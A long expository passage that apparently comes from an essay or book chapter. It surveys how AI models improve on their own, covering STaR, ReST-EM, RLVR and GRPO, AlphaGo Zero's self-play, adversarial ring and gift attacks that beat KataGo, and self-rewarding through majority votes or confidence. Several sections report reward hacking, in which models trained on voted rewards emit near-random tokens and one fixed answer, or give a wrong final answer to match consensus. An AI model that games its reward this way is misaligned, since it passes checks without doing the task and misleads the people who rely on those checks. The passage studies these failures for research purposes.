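Later that year, in *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) combined repeated rounds of training with many attempts at each problem, a method they called ReST-EM. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. The model made 32 attempts at each maths problem and 64 at each programming problem. The researchers checked the maths attempts against reference answers and the programs against test cases. They kept at most ten passing solutions per problem for training, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set.

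"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step weights each output by its reward, which is the replicator equation again, and the second fits the model to the weighted outputs.

On maths, the method raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. Three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the process helped more than extra samples alone. On the programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse even though its score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect it overfitted the small training set.

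Singh and colleagues also compared training the model on its own solutions with training it on human ones, using one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so maths problems. The model learned more from its own solutions, and they suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what it would naturally write.

None of these three papers' main experiments included a model trained on the unchecked solutions for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the format of the task. The best evidence that the check itself matters is still the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which a generator's answers helped a new model only after a verifier had filtered them.

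### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An answer check covers only the last line. If the model forgets the carry in 47 + 85 and then miscounts 4 + 8 as 13, it still gets the correct answer, 132, and the faulty scratchpad passes. Such coincidences are rare in addition, where a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong answer, but common in multiple-choice tests. Random guessing gets 20% of five-option questions right, and Zelikman and colleagues report that crude rules, such as picking the option most similar in meaning to the question, get about 30%.

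Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts, always getting those right, and guesses in the rest. The share of accepted solutions with sound reasoning then depends on how easy the answer is to guess:

| Type of question | Chance that a guess passes | Accepted solutions that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, with a huge number of possible answers | About 0% | About 100% |
| Five options | 20% | 36% |
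| Two options | 50% | 18% |

The filter favours sound reasoning even when a question has only two possible answers, but more than four fifths of the training set would teach the model to guess. Zelikman and colleagues regard filtering out bad reasoning in such cases as an open problem.

More rounds of training help if the questions are new, because guesses fail again at the same rate. If the questions are repeated, lucky solutions keep passing, just as incorrect programs keep passing a fixed set of unit tests. In Singh and colleagues' programming experiment, training scores rose as test scores fell, which fits this explanation. But a model that had memorised sound solutions would show the same pattern.

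Researchers disagree about whether giving hints or sampling more randomly to find extra solutions lets in more bad reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced hints with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, more faulty reasoning led to correct answers, and the scratchpads in the addition task degenerated into nonsense. In preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues, hints produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, so they dropped hints and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that had failed for GPT-J. Their models were much stronger than GPT-J, which may be why a varied sample contained enough good solutions.

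Some evidence suggests that checking a model's answers improves its reasoning as well as its answers. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the explanations. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation above the earlier one. They preferred the later explanation to human-written ones by an even larger margin, though Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people. Some explanations that passed the check were still empty, such as those that only stated that the chosen option had the property in the question.

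Filtering can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes this loss of calibration as a frequent side effect of STaR-style training. An answer check accepts correct solutions whether they are hesitant or confident, and training only on correct solutions gives the model no examples of when its confidence should be low.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

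If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward $J$ that reinforcement learning tries to increase is just the model's accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues show that the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat y$ are the reasoning and answer the model produced. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make this output more likely, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ multiplies it by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Multiplying by 0 has the same effect as deleting the output from the training set. STaR is therefore an approximate form of reinforcement learning that takes many training steps on each batch of solutions before generating the next.

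Most newer methods also push the model away from its wrong answers. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Cai, Fang and colleagues describe in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets the weight

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

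where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With eight attempts, the weights come to:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight on each correct attempt | Weight on each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
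| 8 | 0 | – |

A plain filter would give every correct attempt a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0. With unlimited attempts, subtracting the mean would not change the direction of the update for a problem, because making some outputs more likely already makes others less likely. The subtraction matters when there are only a few attempts. If seven out of eight are correct, a filter trains on the seven and ignores the failure, while GRPO gives the failure the largest weight. If all eight are correct, GRPO leaves the model unchanged, while a filter still trains on them and reinforces whichever solutions happened to come up, which is a form of drift.

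Failed attempts can also help train a verifier. V-STaR learns from the incorrect solutions that STaR discards, and improves a generator and a verifier together. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that V-STaR raised test accuracy by 4% to 17% on programming and maths benchmarks.

Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, partly because the method can start from a base model that has had no fine-tuning on worked solutions. A program determines the reward by comparing a maths answer with the reference or running unit tests on code. In formal mathematics, the program can be a proof checker, which examines every step, so a proof with two errors that happen to cancel doesn't pass. Zelikman and colleagues mention an earlier project that generated many candidate proofs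 for each statement and tested them in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

A clear pass-or-fail reward does not guarantee steady progress. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on competitive programming tasks with this kind of reward. Performance peaked within tens of training steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The paper attributes the fall to over-optimisation on the task itself and rules out forgetting caused by switching between tasks.

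### What happens without an answer check?

Researchers also use "self-improvement" for loops with very different signals. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, so it may include a verifier or even a stronger teacher model. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tests a much simpler loop, in which a model continues its pre-training on text it has written.

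One experiment used two OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, about the size of the LLaMA models that gained from rejection sampling. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens, either with no prompt or as a continuation of 3 or 64 tokens of real text, and then trained on them. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompt, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. After the third round, perplexity on the original training text was worse in every case.

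The training settings probably didn't cause the decline, because the 7-billion model improved when it continued training on real text. Nakamura and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the diversity of the generated text and the benchmark scores. They suggest that the cause was the quality of the text. When GPT-4o compared text the smaller model had written from scratch with the original corpus, it preferred the original 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. These results agree with the earlier calculation that drift should do little damage in a few rounds if the training set is very large.

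In one variant, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote three times as much text, and the researchers kept only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity according to the model itself. The average score was 59.9 before training and 59.5 after one round without the filter. With the filter, it was 59.8 for the lowest-perplexity third, 59.9 for the middle third and 59.5 for the highest. Filtering by the model's own probabilities therefore reduced the loss in two of the three cases but never raised the score above its starting point.

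Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". Their experiment partly supports this by showing that sizeable models do not improve through plain repetition, but no version of it included an external check, and general web text differs from maths problems in many other ways. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports that two smaller models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, also degraded. After five generations of training on their own output, their perplexity was 2.13 and 1.46 times that of matched models trained on real text.

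At least one paper reports a contrary result. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) finds that a model can improve by training on its own unfiltered text if the text suits it, and proposes that such training brings out abilities the model already had.

### Does training add new solutions or only make old ones likelier?

The same suspicion applies to training with an answer check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the coverage of models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. As training went on, accuracy on a single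 attempt rose while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. The base model has the higher average from 14 attempts onward, and with 256 attempts it almost always solves both problems.

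The rarely solved problem is also at a disadvantage during training. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that all fail, in which case every GRPO weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the update. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and may remove the approach the hard problem needs. Similarly, when a favoured gene spreads through a population, its neighbours on the chromosome spread with it, eliminating variants on which selection was not acting.

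Yue and colleagues also found that base models assign substantial probability to the solutions their trained versions produce. They conclude that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model can already produce, and that the base model sets an upper limit on what RLVR can achieve. Training on a stronger teacher's solutions, by contrast, expanded coverage.

#### Are the rare solutions real?

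A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the correct answer 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues note that studies which also consider the reasoning have reached more favourable conclusions about RLVR.

To check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. In AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base models' advantage. Yue and colleagues also tested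 programming, where guessing is much less likely to succeed because a program must pass all its unit tests.

#### When coverage grows

Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that their largest model did better after ReST-EM at every number of attempts they tried, though the advantage was usually greatest for a single attempt. Their procedure limited how far training could narrow the range of the model's answers by running for only a few rounds, starting each round from the original model, and capping the number of solutions per problem.

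Cai and colleagues more recently tried to widen coverage, and their results also confirmed part of the pessimists' case. They tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on three maths benchmarks. Standard RLVR lowered coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points above the base models and also improved accuracy on single attempts.

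In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues measured how many attempts the current model needed for each training problem. They picked ten problems that it could barely solve and ten just beyond its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on problems of suitable difficulty. The teacher supplied solutions that the model's own samples lacked, so the gain is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have found them. The teacher's solutions played the role of a few migrants that bring new variants into a population, where selection spreads them.

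Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that standard training stops too early, which is the idea behind ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Cai and colleagues cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen coverage, and they don't mention a teacher when describing it.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A solution can be "already present" in a base model because it has some tiny probability, yet be practically unreachable. Suppose a model gets each step of an addition right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete a ten-digit sum correctly about 6 times in a million, and 256 attempts would include a correct solution only 0.15% of the time. But it would get two-digit sums right 9% of the time, so filtering those answers would leave plenty of correct ones to train on. If training on short sums raises the accuracy of each step to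 90%, a single attempt at a ten-digit sum succeeds 35% of the time.

Selection has then made it possible to reach a solution that it could not have acted on directly, much as DNA positions that are already right let a population find the next one. GPT-J seemed to improve at addition in this way. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to its training, it solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums of those lengths. Nobody measured how often the original model would have solved them in thousands of attempts.

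Most maths problems do not break down into identical steps. The models that Yue and colleagues tested evidently lost rare solutions faster than they gained new ones from practising on easier problems.

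## What is external in AlphaGo Zero's self-play?

The language models in the last section were trained on problems that people had written and answered. In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started AlphaGo Zero from random play and trained it only on games against itself.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

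### One round of training

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value $v$, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, instead of simply playing the move the network rates most probable.

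Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into a running average for every move along the way. At each step, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average evaluation so far, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave it, $N(a)$ is how many simulations have tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term directs early simulations to the moves the network considers likely. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the average evaluation eventually decides.

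Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but the lines that follow A have an average value of −0.2 and those that follow B average +0.6. With $c = 1$, the search gives A about 40 of its 1,600 simulations and B the rest. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move with probability proportional to its simulation count. After that, it plays the most visited move.

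The game ends when both players pass, when it reaches 722 moves, or when one side's position looks so bad that the program resigns. The result $z$ is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others. Training then reduces the loss

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here $p(a)$ is the network's probability for a move and $\pi(a)$ is the share of simulations the move received. The first term pulls the network's estimate toward the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities toward those of the search. In the example, the network learns to raise B from 20% to about 98%, and its next search starts from that better proposal.

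DeepMind also selected among whole networks. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it as the generator of training games. If the games were independent coin flips, an equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time.

### Better than its human-trained twin

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and kept some hand-designed features.

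AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score was due to a better network design as well as self-play. Silver and colleagues estimate that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

The comparison with human data is cleaner. DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. This result fits the earlier argument that fresh data brings a model closer to its source but not past it.

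### The rules do more than name the winner

The moves and the opponent come from inside the loop under the four-part division, and the criterion comes from the rules. The rules also supply the legal moves and the exact position that follows each one, and the search uses both throughout. Silver and colleagues list a few other built-in facts, such as the shape of the board and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

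Even the result of a game was partly internal, because the program resigned based on its own evaluation. DeepMind therefore disabled resignation in 10% of the games, had the program play them to the end, and used them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would come in games the program could have won.

The two training targets also differ in how external they are. Changing the network's parameters can't change who won a finished game, but it can change which move the search prefers, because the network evaluates the positions the search reaches. So the network learns its moves largely from its own evaluations, yet it improves. In contrast, the language model whose output Nakamura and colleagues filtered by the model's own probabilities never improved on its starting performance.

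The search improves on the network's judgment by working out consequences of the rules that the network hasn't learned yet. Suppose a move allows the opponent to capture twenty stones three moves later. The network may miss this when evaluating the current position. The search plays out the three moves and removes the stones according to the rules, and the network then evaluates a board on which the damage is obvious. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions and scores them without using the network. Once the network has learned to judge endings, the search becomes more reliable a few moves earlier, and so on back toward the opening.

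The search greatly increased playing strength. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. The network alone was slightly weaker than the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144.

The game results carried rather little information by comparison. A win or a loss is at most one bit, so the 4.9 million games of the first run supplied at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The program had to compute the rest of what it learned. In principle, the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, but the calculation is far too long to carry out. Zenil and colleagues note that processing cannot create information about the outside world that was missing from the inputs, but a learner with limited computing power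 can use search to extract information they already contain.

Go is an unusually favourable case because DeepMind could give the program a perfect simulator of the game in a few lines of code. If a program had to predict whether a new drug is toxic, its predictions would be no better than its model of the body, however long it searched.

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and shogi as well as Go in this way. Those games also have exact rules.

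### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

The rules score every finished game correctly, but they can't score a game that nobody plays, so DeepMind added variation to the loop. Besides choosing the first 30 moves partly at random, the program mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. This gives every legal move some chance of being tried, as mutation does for genes. But a pattern that takes dozens of cooperative moves to build will still be rare if neither player has a reason to build it, and a network that misjudges the pattern will hardly ever lose a game because of it.

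In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not access the network's parameters.

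The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo trained under a scoring system suited to computers, in which a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if human players would treat those stones as captured. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until the outcome was settled, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

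They then trained another adversary against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. In most of the games KataGo lost, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

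One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make the game hopeless for him.

More search helped, but not enough. Most simulations end with an evaluation by the same network, so the search can correct the network's mistake only if it follows the right line of play until the capture is close. The search in AlphaGo Zero corrects errors about the near future much better than errors that the network makes throughout that line.

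KataGo's developer suspects that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by passing counts of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This works for an ordinary chain of stones, but the count can go around a ring and include the same points twice. Large rings that matter to the result are rare in normal games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

### Three attempts at a defence

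KataGo's developers tried to fix this by adding the missing positions to its training games. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and they later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The rules and how the winner was decided stayed the same, and only the selection of starting positions changed. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it learned a variant of the attack that won 47% of games.

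Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against all of these programs. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, gives one further result, the 27% in this table:

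| Version of the Go program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
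| Nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are hard to compare because the attackers trained for different lengths of time and the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo. But every defended program lost a large share of its games to a new version of the ring attack. The rings differed in size and in the stones they enclosed, but Tseng and colleagues note that these differences look minor to people, who can defend against all the variants about equally easily.

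They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then can't capture a stone in return because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Presumably the rule had seldom mattered in this way when KataGo played itself.

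Since convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one, because an opponent with identical habits puts little pressure on a program to explore. But *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and tested it against the original adversary from positions where a ring was already forming. The attack succeeded 70% of the time. So a program can also acquire this blind spot from human games, perhaps because rings are rare in those as well.

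A network of the same depth that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost to the attack only 24% of the time. This is an improvement, but the paper didn't test the network against a new adversary trained to beat it, and such adversaries defeated the other defences.

### When beating the last generation is not progress

A program that plays itself wins half its games, however strong it is, so its win rate can't show whether it is improving. DeepMind therefore had to measure progress against other players, such as earlier versions of the program.

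In some games, each generation can beat the one before it without any lasting improvement. Suppose each generation learns the best reply to the previous one in rock-paper-scissors. If the first plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each generation wins every game against the last, but the fourth is identical to the first. Fixed external rules still decide who wins, but a strategy's fitness depends on the current opponent. The result from the section on selection that mean fitness keeps rising therefore does not apply, because it assumed fixed fitnesses. Species that evolve in response to each other can go through similar cycles.

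A learner can escape this cycle by replying to the whole history of past opponents instead of the latest one. Over time, its play approaches one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors, a mixture that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues mention proofs that idealised forms of self-play reach such an equilibrium. AlphaGo Zero is faintly similar in that it trains on its most recent 500,000 games, or about 20 batches of 25,000, although its opponent in every game is the current best network.

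Silver and colleagues saw no sign of the oscillations that earlier researchers had warned about. The KataGo results show that others are only partly right to argue that real games such as Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players get better. The ring adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary, whose general play is terrible. Elo ratings cannot describe all three results, because they place every player on a single line.

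After nine rounds of the arms race, however, the final version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier adversaries, partly because its training data still included games from every previous round. It had learned more and more specific defences, but not the general idea that would make them unnecessary. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computing power, or training against a varied population of opponents, as StarCraft programs have done.

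### Language models that write their own tasks

A language model can use self-play in mathematics and programming, which have no opponent, by writing problems and then solving them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model proposes small programs, and a code executor runs them to determine what they do.

For example, the model might write a program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts what is left, together with the input 3, 1, 3. The executor runs it and gets 1, 3. It accepts the task only if the code has valid syntax, passes a safety check and is deterministic, since a program that returned a random number would have no single correct answer. The system can then turn the program into three kinds of task:

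- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. Both 3, 1, 3 and 1, 1, 3 are correct here.
- In induction, it sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program.

Much as in Go, the model generates the tasks and the attempts, and the executor checks them. But the "zero" in the title refers to the tasks. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, whereas this loop starts with a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

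The executor checks whether an answer is correct, but not whether the task was worth setting. A model could write thousands of slightly different programs that sort lists, and the executor would check every answer perfectly. This matters less in Go, where the purpose of training is to win games. Here the programs are practice for something else, and the executor doesn't measure how well that practice transfers. The model also sees some of its earlier tasks as examples when it proposes new ones, so the tasks form a lineage. Unless something rewards new kinds of task, that lineage can drift, and the solver can develop blind spots for kinds of task that are never proposed, as KataGo did with rings of stones.

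R-Zero also has a language model set its own problems, but it has no executor and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Yang and colleagues regard generating data purely from a model's own parameters as more autonomous than getting it by running code or acting in an environment. This extra autonomy makes the judgment of answers less reliable as the problems become more useful.

Easy problems teach the solver little, so a good task-writer should look for problems the solver only sometimes gets right. Suppose the solver makes nine independent attempts at a problem, and all its wrong attempts give the same answer. If it is right 60% of the time, the most common answer is correct 73% of the time. On a harder problem, where it is right 40% of the time, the most common answer is correct only 27% of the time, so training on that answer usually rewards the mistake. Checking the answers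 with a code executor would give the correct result for both problems.

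## Can a model do the selecting itself?

A model's most common answer to a question is often more reliable than a single attempt, and developers can find it without an answer key. Training on it will reward some mistakes, but it might still improve the model overall. If the improvement lasted, selection would not need an external signal.

Researchers first tried this with ordinary fine-tuning. In 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a language model on the reasoning that led to its majority answers, and its performance improved. Such experiments usually stopped after one round or a few. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested whether the improvement would continue under reinforcement learning.

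The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. In each training step, it wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems. A program found the most common final answer to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that agreed with it and 0 to the rest. A comparison run used the true answers instead of the most common ones, and the models from both runs were tested on competition problems from outside the training data.

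At its best, training on the vote roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each of three problem sets. With two of them, it matched the best result of training on true answers. With the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues published the same year, applies the vote to the test questions themselves, without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites its result for the same Qwen model on 500 maths problems. A vote over 64 attempts gave the correct answer to 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, single attempts were also more accurate on average than the original vote.

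Qwen models have improved even when researchers gave them rewards unrelated to correctness, so the vote may contribute little to some of these gains.

### Rewards for confidence and self-judgement

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most conversation. Confidence is available for any text. One measure, self-certainty, gives an output $y$ of $|y|$ tokens the reward

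$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $\pi$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $U$ gives every token the same probability. The reward is zero if the model considers all tokens equally likely at every step, and it grows as the model concentrates on a few. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several other confidence rewards, including the probability of the whole output and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They all reward the model for being sure.

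The model can also grade its own work, as in the self-rewarding models introduced in 2024. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that combines grades with confidence. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each from 0 to 1. The procedure discards the low-scoring ones, picks the remaining response to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token, and trains the model on it.

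### What happens with longer training

When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving. The model also deteriorated on an easier problem set when it trained on the set more than twice. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped because the model's solutions had begun to agree almost perfectly. The model was writing essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

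Giving the same final answer to every problem maximizes the reward, because every vote is then unanimous and every solution earns a 1. Learning to solve the problems would also produce agreement, but a fixed answer is easier to learn when the problems are hard.

Later experiments with other models and tasks mostly found the same rise and fall. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared voting and self-certainty over long training runs:

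| Model and subject | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | Performance stays stable | Collapses after about 200 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Reward spikes, then performance falls | Collapses completely |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, maths | Performance falls while reward rises | Performance falls while reward rises |

The only stable combination was a maths-specialised model trained on maths problems. He and colleagues likewise conclude that the timing of the collapse depends much more on the model's prior knowledge than on engineering choices. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming. They helped early in training, but prolonged training risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

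The signals also fail in different ways. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes wrote shorter and shorter solutions. In one case, it reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer to reach consensus. A model rewarded for low entropy repeated a small set of tokens until it reached the length limit.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. In an extreme case from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on problems from the 2025 AIME, and almost none of its majority answers were correct. During training, its solutions became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero. In another experiment, taking more attempts per problem made the votes steadier, but this only reduces the effect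 of chance. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, a larger vote will choose it more reliably.

The training algorithm can make weak votes more harmful. GRPO gives rewarded attempts more weight when they are rare, so when voting decides the reward, the least trustworthy votes produce the largest weights, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out. If an answer wins with only four of 32 attempts, each of the four gets seven times the weight it would get if 28 had agreed. To prevent this, the paper withholds the positive reward unless one answer is clearly ahead.

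#### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to those problems to choose the stopping point. The model at that point was also close to its best on the other tests. The true answers are an external signal because they determine which version of the model is kept, though very few of them are needed.

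Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse considerably and brought accuracy to about the level reached by training on the true answers to all the problems. It worked even when the researchers identified the easy problems by how often the model gave the same answer.

In the remaining approach, the original model voted once on every problem, and those answers stayed fixed throughout training. This worked about as well as continually updating the votes, and training was much more stable. The fixed answers pass the first section's test for an external signal, because changing the model's parameters cannot change them. But they come entirely from the original model, so a signal can be independent of the current model without adding any knowledge the loop lacked at the start.

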